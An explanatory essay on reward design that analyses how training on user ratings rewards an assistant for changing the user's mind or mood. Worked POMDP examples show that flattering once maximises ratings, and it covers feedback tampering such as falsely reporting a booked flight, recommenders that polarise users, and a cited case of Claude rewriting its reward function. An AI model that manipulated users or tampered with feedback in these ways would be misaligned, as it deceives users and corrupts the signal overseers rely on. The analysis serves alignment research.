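Ratings depend partly on lasting traits that a conversation is unlikely to change. Papangelis, Chartier and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding How People Rate Their Conversations*, found that users with more agreeable personalities gave a conversational agent higher ratings. If we count personality as part of $m$, ratings like these pass the fixed-transcript test, because an agreeable and a disagreeable person can rate the same conversation differently. But an assistant is unlikely to make someone more agreeable during a conversation, so the policy has little opportunity to raise its ratings by changing this trait.

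The policy's effect on the participant may be brief or lasting. A compliment might lift someone's mood for a few minutes, while a conviction that they were right to cut off a friend might last for years and lose them the friendship. A rating given at the end of the chat depends on $m$ at that moment, not on how $m$ changes later. If both effects add half a point to the rating, training reinforces them equally, although the second is much more serious.

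We know little about how long these changes last. Cheng and colleagues measured convictions right after the conversation and then told participants that the AI's stance had been assigned, so the study could not show whether the effect would have lasted. In the experiment by Morabito and colleagues, the effect of the initial description lasted through three tasks of at least five minutes each, all in a single session. Khadpe and colleagues cite earlier research in which expectations still affected evaluations after weeks of using a service. Moods presumably fade fastest, but the mood studies above did not follow participants over time.

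### Separating preferences from beliefs and feelings

Developers might want to train on what participants really prefer and leave out mistaken beliefs and passing moods. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) explain why this is difficult in the appendices of *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They use "cognitive state" to mean everything within a person that affects how they evaluate an AI's behavior, including preferences, values, beliefs and emotions. They note that the boundaries between these are contested.

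The usual formula for fitting reward models to raters' choices includes the scores of the two responses but no term for the rater's state. If a false belief made the rater choose one response, the fitting procedure can only account for that choice by giving the response a higher score. In examples from Carroll and colleagues, a system that learns from clicks may infer that people prefer clickbait, and one that observes someone give in and eat a donut may infer that they wanted it all along, even if they had said beforehand that they didn't.

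When a weak chess player makes a terrible move, a system that assumes competent play will infer that the player is trying to lose, but the move also fits a player who wants to win and plays badly. Carroll and colleagues cite proofs that, in general, nobody can recover both a person's goals and their errors from behavior alone. Better statistics therefore won't solve the problem without a further assumption from outside the data.

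Ratings have the same problem. As a rough illustration, suppose a rating is the sum of three parts,

$$R = v + b + h$$

where $v$ is the value the participant would put on the conversation if well informed and in an ordinary mood, $b$ is what a mistaken belief adds, and $h$ is what the mood of the moment adds. A rating of 5 could be $5 + 0 + 0$ or $3 + 1 + 1$. Someone who gives the approving AI a 5 may have wanted support and received it, may wrongly think that its verdict was impartial, or may just be enjoying the praise. Correcting the belief would lower the rating in the second case, and waiting a day might lower it in the third, but the number itself doesn't tell us which case we have.

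Experiments can isolate some of the effects that a participant's beliefs, mood and expectations have on ratings. Cheng and colleagues assigned the human and AI labels at random, so we know that believing the author was human added 0.64 points on average. A developer could in principle measure and subtract other influences in the same way, but only those that someone has thought of and can vary at random. Even then, the developer would know the average effect but little about the effect on one person's rating.

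It is also unclear which influences on ratings should be removed. Carroll and colleagues consider someone who doesn't want breakfast because they have just eaten it. It would be odd to say that this person's preferences had changed, and the same is true of someone who judges an assistant differently after learning a new fact. Carroll and colleagues think it reasonable not to count such shifts as preference changes, but excluding them requires a method for distinguishing them from real preference changes. Without one, the learned reward will mix the two.

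Even with a perfect record of the participant's beliefs, a designer would have to choose which beliefs the reward should use. If the reward depends on the participant's actual beliefs, a policy can gain by making them less accurate. Carroll and colleagues mention an alternative, which is to evaluate everything as the person would if their beliefs were correct. In the forest chat, a survey of the site could supply the correct belief. In the experiments with imagined dilemmas, Cheng and colleagues relied on the verdict of forum members. In the live conversations, participants discussed their own conflicts, which the researchers had deliberately kept ambiguous. The AI took its assigned side regardless of the merits, so some participants who became more convinced that they were right may have been right.

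## The participant's mental state as the hidden state of a decision process

A policy's messages may change what a participant believes or feels, and the participant's replies may not reveal the change. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) models both the change and the replies by treating the participant as the policy's environment and their mental state as the part the policy cannot observe.

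*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) starts from the simpler Markov decision process, in which an agent in some state takes an action, receives a reward, and moves to a new state. The reward and the probability of each new state depend only on the current state and the action, and the agent always knows its current state. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent doesn't know its state and has to rely on observations, which are only evidence about it. The paper's example is a robot in an office building where many corridors look alike. The view from one spot fits several places, so the robot has to remember where it has been.

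### The pieces of the model

The state of a rated conversation has two parts. The policy can read the first, the record so far $\tau$, in full. It cannot read the second, the participant's mental state $m$, at all. In the forest chat, $m$ would include whether the person believes that the site is scrubland. Each turn then goes as follows:

1. The policy reads $\tau$ and writes a message $a$, its action.
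2. The message may change the participant's mental state. The transition $T(m' \mid m, a)$ gives the probability that it goes from $m$ to $m'$.
3. The participant writes a reply $u$, which is the policy's only observation. The reply model $O(u \mid m', a)$ gives the probability of each possible reply.
4. The record grows by $a$ and $u$, and the next turn starts from $m'$.

After the last turn, the participant gives the rating $g(\tau, m)$. This is the only reward, and we can set the discount $\gamma$ to 1, so the policy's total reward is the rating. To model a fixed evaluator instead, we replace $g(\tau, m)$ with $f(\tau)$ and leave the rest unchanged.

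Keeping $T$ and $O$ separate lets the model represent a message that changes someone's mental state without showing in their reply. In the forest chat, the scrubland message gave the person a false belief. They then asked what the town would gain, but someone who doubted the answer could also have asked that.

Kaelbling and her co-authors point out that a POMDP does not distinguish between actions that change the world and actions that gather information, since most actions do both. For example, if an assistant asks "Does that make sense so far?", the user's answer may reveal confusion, and the question itself may make the user feel looked after.

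### Inferring the mental state from replies

Someone who knew $T$ and $O$ could work out from the record how likely each mental state is. Let $b(m)$ be the probability of $m$ before the next message. (The letter $b$ now stands for a belief about the participant, not for anything the participant believes.) After message $a$ and reply $u$, Bayes' rule gives

$$b'(m') = \frac{O(u \mid m', a)\, \sum_m T(m' \mid m, a)\, b(m)}{\Pr(u \mid a, b)}$$

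It is easiest to read the numerator from right to left. The old belief $b(m)$ contains everything inferred so far. Multiplying it by $T(m' \mid m, a)$ and adding up over all $m$ gives a forecast, the probability that the participant is in state $m'$ after reading the message. The factor $O(u \mid m', a)$ then corrects the forecast for the reply, raising the probability of states in which that reply was likely and lowering the others. A reply that is equally likely in every state corrects nothing. The denominator is the overall probability of the reply. It is the same for every $m'$ and only makes the new probabilities add up to 1, so people often leave it out and write

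$$b'(m') \propto O(u \mid m', a) \sum_m T(m' \mid m, a)\, b(m)$$

A belief computed in this way is a sufficient statistic, which means that nothing else in the record would tell us more about the participant's current state. The expected rating is then

$$\sum_m b(m)\, g(\tau, m)$$

The formula for this kind of reward holds only when the agent's belief is computed correctly. Kaelbling and her co-authors concede that the reward looks strange, because the agent seems to earn it merely for believing that things are going well. But an overly optimistic belief doesn't earn the policy anything, because the rating depends on the participant's actual state.

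### Three turns of solving or flattering

A small invented example shows what the model implies. A user brings a problem to an assistant that has three turns. In each turn the assistant either solves one step of the problem or flatters the user, and $q$ is the number of steps it solves. The user starts out neutral. Each flattering turn makes a neutral user warm toward the assistant with probability 0.8, and a warm user stays warm until the end. The mental state $m$ therefore has only two values. The participant's expected rating is

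$$0.2 + 0.2\,q + 0.3 \text{ if warm}$$

A fixed evaluator who judges only the work gives $0.2 + 0.2\,q$.

An assistant that flatters once solves two steps, which raise the rating from 0.2 to 0.6. The user is warm with probability 0.8, which adds $0.8 \times 0.3 = 0.24$ on average, so the expected rating is 0.84. If the assistant flatters twice, the user is still neutral with probability $0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.04$, so the expected rating is $0.4 + 0.96 \times 0.3 = 0.688$.

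| Flattering turns | Steps solved | Participant's expected rating | Evaluator's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.688 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.498 | 0.20 |

Training on the evaluator's scores favors solving all three steps, while training on the participant's ratings favors flattering the participant once. The flattery works equally well in any turn because the participant's warmth lasts.

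To find the point at which flattery starts to pay, replace the bonus of 0.3 with an unknown $w$. With $k$ flattering turns, the expected rating is

$$0.2 + 0.2\,(3-k) + w\,(1 - 0.2^k)$$

The first flattering turn reduces the reward by 0.2 and adds $0.8w$, so it raises the total reward if the bonus $w$ is greater than $0.2/0.8 = 0.25$. The second also reduces the reward by 0.2 but adds only $0.16w$, because only one user in five is still neutral, so $w$ would have to be greater than 1.25. With a bonus of 0.3, the best assistant flatters the user once and spends its other turns on the task, which is probably harder to notice than constant flattery.

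The bonus of 0.3 is larger than the experimental evidence supports. In the live conversations that Cheng and colleagues studied, the approving AI was rated only about 0.08 of the scale's range higher than the disapproving one. On a scale from 0 to 1, a gain of 0.08 wouldn't make up for a lost step worth 0.2. But the assistant in the example also loses more than usual by flattering, because it has to choose between giving a compliment and solving a step. A real assistant can do both in the same message. If the compliment doesn't get in the way of solving the step, any bonus above zero increases the reward from the participant, while the evaluator's score stays the same.

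### Adding a thank-you

Now suppose the user writes one closing reply before giving the rating. A warm user says thank you with probability 0.9 and a neutral user with probability 0.3. After one flattering turn, the forecast is that the user is warm with probability 0.80. If the closing reply is a thank-you, the update gives

$$b'(\text{warm}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.8}{0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.72}{0.78} \approx 0.92$$

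Without a thank-you, the probability falls to $0.08/0.22 \approx 0.36$. The expected rating is about 0.88 in the first case and 0.71 in the second. Since the thank-you comes 78% of the time, the average is still 0.84. The closing reply comes too late for the policy to act on, so the best plan stays the same. (An evaluator who gave higher scores to conversations that end in thanks would change the calculation.)

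If the user replied after every turn, with the same odds of a thank-you, the policy could act on the replies. In the last turn, flattery gains 0.24 if the user is still neutral and nothing if they are already warm, while solving a step always gains 0.2. Flattering again is therefore better than solving a step only if the probability of warmth is below 1/6. One reply without thanks after the flattering turn leaves that probability at 0.36, which is too high to flatter again. If the assistant then solves a step and again gets no thanks, the probability drops to about 0.08. The best rule is to flatter first, solve a step next, and flatter again in the last turn only if neither reply contained a thank-you.

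This rule raises the expected rating from 0.840 to 0.842. The fixed plan of flattering once, which ignores the replies, still achieves nearly all of the possible gain over honest work.

### Exploiting a state without representing it

The rule above is stated in terms of thank-yous, not warmth, and an assistant could follow it without calculating any probabilities. More generally, because the belief $b$ is computed from the record, for every policy that uses the belief, some other policy maps the record directly to the same messages.

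Kaelbling and her co-authors illustrate this with an agent facing two doors, one of which hides a tiger. Opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100, and opening the other gives 10. The agent can also listen, which gives a reward of −1 and indicates the correct side 85% of the time. Calculating the best policy involves beliefs throughout, but an agent that starts with no idea where the tiger is can follow that policy just by counting. It listens until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other.

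Training can find such rules without a model of the participant. Let $\theta$ stand for the policy's adjustable parameters, $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid \tau_t)$ for the probability that it writes message $a_t$ after the record $\tau_t$, and $b_0$ for the odds of each starting state. The probability of a whole conversation, including the mental states nobody sees, is

$$b_0(m_0) \prod_t \pi_\theta(a_t \mid \tau_t)\; T(m_{t+1} \mid m_t, a_t)\; O(u_t \mid m_{t+1}, a_t)$$

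A common family of training methods, called policy gradients, adjusts $\theta$ in the direction that raises the expected reward. To find that direction, we take the logarithm of this product, which turns it into a sum, and ask how each term changes with $\theta$. The terms for $b_0$, $T$ and $O$ don't contain $\theta$, so they drop out. What remains is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[g] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\, g(\tau, m) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid \tau_t) \Big]$$

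The developer can estimate the right-hand side from a sample of conversations, using the record of each conversation, the policy's probabilities, and the participant's numerical rating. The participant's mental state affects the rating, but nobody needs to know what that state was. *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation* (Baxter and Bartlett, 2011) presents an algorithm of this type for POMDPs in general and lists among its advantages that it requires "no knowledge of the underlying state".

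In the flattery example, one such update might use ten conversations, five in which the assistant solves every step and five in which it flatters once. If each participant gives exactly the rating expected in their state, the first five conversations get 0.8 each. Of the other five, four end with a warm user and get 0.9, and one ends with a neutral user and gets 0.6. The average of all ten is 0.82. An update that compares each reward with the group's average, like the one Baldo and colleagues describe, gives the conversations without flattery an advantage of −0.02 each. The flattering ones get +0.08 four times and −0.22 once, or +0.02 on average. The update therefore makes flattery more frequent, even though the data don't record which users were warm. Real ratings vary much more, so it would take many more conversations to detect a difference this small.

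In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) observed this kind of learning in a simulation. Their recommender showed a simulated user 30 political articles, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Its only input was how many articles it had shown from each source and how many of them the user had clicked. Each user had hidden probabilities of clicking, which the recommender never estimated. Seeing articles from the opposing side made left-wing and right-wing users more likely to click on articles from their own side.

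The recommender learned by trial and error to maximize clicks with a three-phase strategy. It first tested the user's leanings, then showed mostly articles from the opposing side, even though these got few clicks. In the second half of the session, it showed articles from the user's own side, which the user was now more likely to click. It used the same strategy on partisan users who weren't in its training. With centrists, whom it couldn't polarize, it mostly followed their existing tastes.

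Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarizing effect into the simulation, so the result isn't evidence of how real readers react. The reward also counted clicks, which are closer to replies than to ratings. Repeated training runs kept producing the polarizing strategy, even though a much cruder one earned about as many clicks without deliberately polarizing anyone. The simulation does show that a learner can find and use an effect on a hidden state that is absent from its inputs.

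A policy that doesn't need to represent the mental state may do so anyway. *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (Lambrechts, 2022) reports experiments on networks with a memory that learned to act in POMDPs. As training went on, the networks' internal activity became more closely related to the correct beliefs about hidden variables that mattered for acting well, and less related to beliefs about irrelevant ones. By analogy, a policy trained on participants' ratings might learn to track the user's warmth if doing so raised its reward. In the flattery example, tracking warmth is worth only 0.002, so training would do little to encourage it.

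Language models seem to have some of this ability before anyone trains them on ratings. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six openly available models long sequences of letters produced by random processes with hidden states. A linear formula could recover the correct probabilities of the hidden states from the models' internal activity. At the best layer, the fit ranged from 0.83 to 0.99, where 1 is perfect. When the researchers replaced the probabilities encoded in this activity with unrelated ones, the models' predictions became much worse, so the models had evidently been using the originals.

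Unlike a conversation, the processes had only a few hidden states and weren't influenced by the models' output. The predictions also took 5,000 to 10,000 letters to settle. A chat is much shorter, although a model trained on a great deal of human conversation doesn't have to learn how people behave from scratch.

### Aura, a reward defined on the user's state

A reward can depend on $m$ without anyone giving a rating. *Aura* (Schuchert and Holz, 2026) describes an assistant that watches the user's face through a webcam and can change its style in the middle of an answer. The POMDP has four user states: engaged, confused, frustrated and bored. The assistant can carry on as before or switch to an analogy, an example, a summary, simpler wording or a more supportive tone. The participant-state reward is positive when the user is engaged and negative in the other three states, with a small penalty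 for intervening.

The observation in Aura is the user's face rather than a written reply. Software turns the webcam images into estimated probabilities for the four states, and the belief update above combines them with what the system already believes. Aura then chooses the action

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_m b(m)\, Q^*(m, a)$$

where $Q^*(m, a)$ is the total discounted reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $m$, calculated in advance as if the state were visible. In one of the paper's illustrations, the system assigns a probability of 57% to confusion and responds by giving an example.

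With four states and six actions, the transition model has $4 \times 6 \times 4 = 96$ probabilities. Schuchert and Holz had too few long records of real users to estimate them, so they had GPT-4o write 24,929 artificial sessions and counted how often each action led from one state to another. Aura's estimates of what helps a frustrated person therefore depend on how GPT-4o portrays such people. Schuchert and Holz acknowledge that real users may behave in more complicated ways, and that faces are an unreliable guide to what people feel.

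They tested the system with 20 people who had to learn distinctions such as the one between two types of statistical error. Conversations with Aura took 73 seconds on average, compared with 93 for GPT-4o and 100 for Llama 3, the model Aura is built on. Participants rated their own understanding before and after, and reported 59% of the possible improvement with Aura, 54% with GPT-4o and 41% with Llama 3. But when they applied what they had learned to new cases, their accuracy was almost the same with all three systems: 89.3% with Aura, 90.4% with GPT-4o and 89.8% with Llama 3.

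This could be good news, since people learned as much in less time, and scores near 90% left little room for improvement. Still, how much people felt they had learned varied more between the systems than what they could do afterwards. Aura's reward wouldn't reflect such a gap, because it treats engaged users who have understood the material as being in the same state as those who only feel that they have.

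A reward can also specify the state that the user should end up in. *Stop Training Against Soft Users* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewards a policy for moving a simulated user's beliefs, desires and intentions toward a target. In one task, the target is for the user to intend to donate to charity. Other POMDPs of conversation differ mainly in their hidden state. It may be a goal that the user keeps throughout, as in *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026), or a condition that each message can alter, as in the health counseling system in *Know You Before You Speak* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026).

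### What the model assumes

The methods of Kaelbling and her co-authors require a list of all possible states and a complete and correct model of how they change. The flattery example meets both requirements because it has two mental states and a few invented probabilities. For a real participant, even twenty beliefs, each either held or not, would make more than a million possible mental states, and every possible message would need its own table of transitions between them.

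The mental state also has to contain everything the participant remembers. We wrote the transition as $T(m' \mid m, a)$, so earlier messages can influence the next state only through $m$. In the flattery example, the user retains only warmth from being flattered. The user never becomes suspicious of a second compliment or loses warmth when the assistant returns to work. A more realistic model would need more states to represent both reactions.

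The belief will be wrong if the probabilities used to calculate it are wrong. If neutral users actually say thank you 80% of the time out of politeness, a thank-you should raise the probability of warmth only from 0.80 to about 0.82, but using the original 30% would give 0.92. The example also uses the same probabilities for every user, although flattery works much better on some people than on others.

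These assumptions limit our hand calculations more than they limit training. The policy-gradient formula needs only a sample of conversations with their ratings, and real participants provide the transitions and replies by reacting. The policy has to try flattery occasionally to learn that it raises ratings, but learning this doesn't require a long horizon. Even if training credits only the final message with the rating, flattering a neutral user in that message raises the rating by 0.24 on average, compared with 0.2 for solving a step.

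## Why only one kind of reward pays for changing the participant

In the three-turn example, flattering the user once raised the participant's rating and lowered the evaluator's score. Those numbers were invented. The general claim is that participants' ratings give a policy an incentive to change the participant and a fixed evaluator's scores don't. It rests on three premises:

1. Training favors whatever raises the expected reward, by any causal route.
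2. The rating varies with the participant's mental state even when the transcript stays the same.
3. The policy's messages can move that mental state, in ways that matter to the rating, within the horizon.

If all three are true, some change in the participant raises the expected reward, and training credits that gain to the message that caused it.

To see how the premises fit together, compare a message $a$ with an alternative $\bar a$. Let $\tau_a$ and $m_a$ be the transcript and the mental state that result from $a$, and $\tau_{\bar a}$ and $m_{\bar a}$ those that result from $\bar a$. The difference in expected rating is the sum of two parts:

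$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[g(\tau_a, m_a) - g(\tau_a, m_{\bar a})]}_{\text{through the person}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[g(\tau_a, m_{\bar a}) - g(\tau_{\bar a}, m_{\bar a})]}_{\text{through the transcript}}$$

The term $g(\tau_a, m_{\bar a})$, which appears in both parts, is the hypothetical rating that the transcript with $a$ would get from a person in the mental state that $\bar a$ would have produced. Suppose the user in the example is still neutral before the last turn, $a$ flatters them and $\bar a$ solves a step. Compared with solving a step, flattery raises the rating by 0.24 through its effect on the user and lowers it by 0.2 through its effect on the transcript, for a total of +0.04. Premise 3 makes the two mental states differ, and premise 2 lets that difference affect the rating. By premise 1, training responds to the total, regardless of which part it came from.

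The conclusion is fairly weak because it doesn't specify which change in the participant raises the reward, or whether the gain exceeds the reward the message loses through its effect on the transcript. Even a policy whose messages could only annoy people would have an incentive to avoid annoying them.

The first premise also depends on how training assigns credit. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) points out that changing the training method can activate a previously hidden incentive to change users. One such method is population-based training, in which developers run several systems side by side and periodically replace the worst with copies of the best. In a simulation of content recommendation, this method led to earlier, faster and larger changes in users' interests. A developer who trains a chatbot on single messages but then keeps whichever version earned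 the best ratings over a month might bring back a long horizon in the same way.

### Removing the second premise

For a fixed evaluator, we replace $g(\tau, m)$ with $f(\tau)$. The part of the difference that goes through the person becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[f(\tau_a) - f(\tau_a)] = 0$$

whatever the message did to the participant. The other two premises can still be true. Training still favors whatever raises the score, and messages still change people, but the change itself earns nothing.

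This argument assumes that the participant's mental state cannot affect the score in any other way, such as through the replies that a changed person writes. The argument holds without qualification if the evaluator scores a single message and the record ends there. If the score also counted whether the user came back the next day, mental state could affect it that way, and the evaluator would no longer be fixed because it would use information from outside the record.

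### Two causal graphs

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) offers a way to check for such routes using causal influence diagrams, which are graphs with three kinds of node. A square stands for the agent's decision, a diamond for the reward (which the paper calls utility), and a circle for anything else. A solid arrow means that one thing may influence another, and a dotted arrow into the square marks something the agent knows when it decides. The arrows never form a loop.

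In the graph for a participant's rating, the square is the policy's message. One arrow runs from it to the transcript and on to the rating. Another runs from the message to the participant's mental state and on to the rating. The graph for a fixed evaluator is the same except that it has no arrow from the mental state to the reward. The message still affects the mental state, but the path stops there. (If the user replies before the score, the graph also needs an arrow from the mental state to the transcript, which opens the path again.)

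In Everitt and colleagues' example, a system recommends posts and gets reward for clicks. The posts affect clicks directly and also affect the user's opinions, which affect later clicks. If emotional users click more predictably, the system can get more reward by showing posts that stir strong emotions.

The paper defines an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable $X$. Roughly, an agent has one if it would matter to its reward how its decision affected $X$, leaving aside the decision's other effects. Formally, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$,

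$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid \mathbf{pa}] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid \mathbf{pa}]$$

Here $\mathbf{pa}$ is what the agent observes and $U$ is its total reward. $U_{X_d}$ is the reward it would get if $X$ took the value that some decision $d$ would give it, but the actual decision stayed the same. This is the same kind of hypothetical as $g(\tau_a, m_{\bar a})$ above.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a graph with a single decision allows such an incentive on $X$ if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through $X$ to the reward. The participant's graph has such a path through the mental state, but the fixed evaluator's graph, without replies, does not.

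### What depends on the numbers

If no path in the diagram runs through the mental state, the policy has no control incentive on it, however impressionable the users or capable the policy. A path through the mental state shows only that an incentive is possible, because an arrow means that one thing may depend on another, and the dependence could be zero. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) states the general rule that a diagram can establish the absence of such goals but never their presence. A diagram also can't show which of two incentives is stronger.

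The last turn of the flattery example shows how much the numbers matter. The user is still neutral, solving a step is worth 0.2, and the bonus for a warm user varies:

| Bonus for warmth | Gain from flattery through the person | Control incentive on warmth | Best last message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No | Solve a step |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | Yes | Solve a step |
| 0.3 | 0.24 | Yes | Flatter |

The same diagram applies to all three rows. In the middle row, the assistant has an incentive that it doesn't act on, because flattering loses it more reward than it gains.

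Kasirzadeh and Evans make a similar distinction in their work on recommenders. They call the manipulation of users "learnable" if influencing users' preferences would raise the system's reward. The system "exploits" it if, in at least one situation, its trained policy chooses differently from a policy trained the same way in a world where recommendations didn't affect preferences. By this test, the assistant in the last row exploits the user's warmth, but the one in the middle row doesn't. Developers can easily make this comparison in a simulation, but they can't train on real people who are unaffected by messages.

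### Tampering with feedback

A participant who rates a conversation is part of the process that produces the reward. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues study what happens when an agent can interfere with that process. They distinguish two kinds of tampering: influencing the reward function itself and corrupting the information it receives. The first kind includes *feedback tampering*, in which the agent influences the human feedback that trains the reward function.

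One illustration is a small grid in which an agent should collect diamonds, but its initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. Visiting the user corrects the mistake. The agent can also step on a tile that switches the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1. An ordinary reward-maximizing agent does best by setting both rewards to +1 and collecting everything.

Both kinds of tampering have counterparts in conversation. An assistant can change how someone judges by persuading them to care less about accuracy. It can also leave their standards unchanged but corrupt the information they judge by, for example by falsely reporting that it booked a flight. If the developer then trains a reward model on the person's ratings, either kind of tampering will have influenced the training feedback.

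Kasirzadeh and Evans object to this label for recommenders. A recommender's reward function is a fixed rule that counts clicks, and the user is part of the environment, so they prefer the term "transition tampering". I think both descriptions can apply to a rated chat, since the user's thumbs-up supplies the reward while their typed replies determine the policy's next input.

The graph also doesn't show whether an influence is tampering. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues count an influence as tampering only if it breaks the conditions under which the designers expected the reward to be right. Suppose the designers of a travel assistant rely on users knowing whether they have a ticket. A false report that a ticket is booked breaks that condition and a true one doesn't, although both raise the rating along the same path through the user's beliefs.

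One remedy is to have the agent judge future outcomes by its current reward function, so that it gains nothing from a later change to that function. The version that removes the incentive completely requires the function to be "private", meaning that it can't directly affect the rest of the environment. A program on a secure computer might come close to this, but a participant's judgment can't, because the beliefs behind the rating also shape the participant's next reply. Kasirzadeh and Evans raise a related problem for recommenders and conclude that most remedies for reward tampering don't apply to it.

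They think a more promising remedy is to model the user's preferences at the start and reward the system for the clicks that this model predicts. Everitt, Carey and colleagues suggest the same thing, and stress that the model must predict what the original user would click, not what someone already influenced by earlier posts would. But people also change on their own. Kasirzadeh and Evans note that if a user develops an interest in politics, a system with an outdated model would keep recommending very little political content.

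### Taking the path out of the objective

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt generalize this idea in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022). They call a part of the environment *delicate* if it is hard to say what we want for it and deliberately influencing it can easily do harm. Their example is a person's political beliefs. They train the agent only on the effects of its actions that don't pass through the delicate part, instead of writing a reward for the right beliefs.

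To do this, the designer calculates the reward as if the delicate part had developed as it would have under some default action. In our notation, the agent maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}[g(\tau_a, m_{\bar a})]$$

which drops the gain through the person and keeps the gain through the transcript. In the last turn of the flattery example, the designer would rate both options as if the user had stayed neutral, so solving a step wins by 0.2. The replies in $\tau_a$ would also have to come from the unchanged person, which closes the route that a fixed evaluator leaves open.

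Farquhar and colleagues demonstrate the method with an agent that is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. A long path gives a reward of 1 and a short path gives 10, but a person is blocking the short path, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and gets 10. The path-specific agent calculates its reward as if the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing them and takes the long path. If the person ends up in the river by accident, it takes the short path. Likewise, an assistant trained this way could respond when a user became upset, but would have no incentive to upset them.

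The calculation requires knowing how the delicate part would have developed. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a trusted default policy, using a rule for how the state normally changes, or holding that state at its initial value. If mental states are hidden, the agent can't do the calculation, though a designer who knew them could. Experiments alone generally can't identify the effects over more than one step. For a live conversation, someone would have to work out how the participant would have rated the same transcript in a different state of mind. A fixed evaluator avoids this problem because it doesn't consult the participant.

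### Changing people without an incentive

Removing the incentive to change people doesn't stop a policy from changing them. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method in the recommendation simulation from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, where users become more interested in whatever they see. Path-specific training slowed but didn't stop the drift in users' preferences, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they showed users the same topics more often.

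The method therefore makes a system safe only if the delicate state is what Farquhar and colleagues call *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. They say this is hard to prove, and give the example of a user for whom the most interesting content also happens to be radicalizing. Similarly, in the forest chat, an evaluator who can't check the site could reward a confident answer about scrubland that leaves the person with a false belief, even though the belief contributed nothing to the score.

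*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) relates the distinction to intention. It counts an outcome as intended if the outcome is a means to the agent's goal, which excludes accidental side effects. A robot surgeon whose operation kills the patient it was meant to save did not intend the death. The paper also mentions a broader legal notion, indirect intent, which includes side effects that are almost certain. By that standard, a developer who knows that a training method reliably leaves users misinformed can't excuse it on the grounds that the reward doesn't depend on what users believe.

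The distinction still affects which messages training favors. Rewarding changes in the participant can lead training to favor a message that has no merit except its effect on them. Without that reward, such effects come only with messages that score well for other reasons, so they are less likely to grow as the policy gets better at influencing people, though they are not necessarily less harmful.

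### Changes that are worth paying for

Some conversations are meant to change the participant. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a mathematics tutor partly on how often a student could solve the problem after the lesson. With a real student, this reward would depend on what the student had learned. In the paper, however, a language model played the student and answered based on the dialogue, so strictly speaking the reward was a function of the transcript.

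The full reward was

$$r = r_{\text{sol}} + \lambda\,(r_{\text{ped}} - 1)$$

where $r_{\text{sol}}$ is the share of correct answers after the lesson, and $r_{\text{ped}}$ is 1 if all the model judges accept the teaching and 0 otherwise. The weight $\lambda$ sets the penalty for bad teaching.

| Tutor | Rise in solve rate (points) | Lessons that gave away the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
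| Trained with $\lambda = 0$ | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| Trained with $\lambda = 1.5$ | 21.2 | 5.4% |

With no penalty, the tutor learned to tell students the answer, since that was the easiest way to get them to give it. The penalty stopped most of this, and the gain was still larger than before training. When one version was trained without the solve rate in its reward, the gain was only 7.6 points. Evidently, judging the teaching from the transcript did not work as well as checking whether the student could solve the problem.

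*StudentSim* (2026) reports a similar success in chess, using a simulated student trained to behave like real ones. The reward was the quality of the move this student chose after reading the tutor's guidance. Competitive players rated this tutor above both one without reinforcement learning and one trained with GPT-5.4 as the student.

So the argument from the three premises doesn't show that participant-state rewards are bad. A reward for learning rises through a change in the person, just as a reward for flattery does. It matters whether the person would want that change. A developer who stops the reward from depending on the person's mental state removes the incentive to teach along with the incentive to mislead.

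### What reward pays for and what a model pursues

Training a model on participants' ratings doesn't necessarily make it try to get high ratings by manipulating people. In 2022, the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that reward is not, in general, what a trained system aims at. Rewards strengthen the computations that led to them, and those computations need not involve any thought of reward. An assistant rewarded when users respond warmly may simply develop a habit of complimenting them.

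This objection doesn't affect the three premises, because they concern which messages become more frequent. In the flattery example, training reinforced compliments even though the policy represented neither the user's warmth nor the rating. The objection does block a prediction about new situations. If ratings stopped depending on compliments, a model with a habit of complimenting people would presumably keep doing so, while a model that pursued ratings would switch to whatever raised them.

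In a follow-up, *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner separates pursuing reward for its own sake from finding unintended ways to score well, and argues that language models mostly do the second. One piece of evidence is an Anthropic experiment in which Claude was nudged toward rewriting its own reward function and did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. But Turner has dropped one of the original arguments, which assumed that a system wouldn't know about reward early in training, whereas language models have already read about it. Some readers replied that the distinction makes little practical difference, since a system that games its task causes much the same trouble either way.

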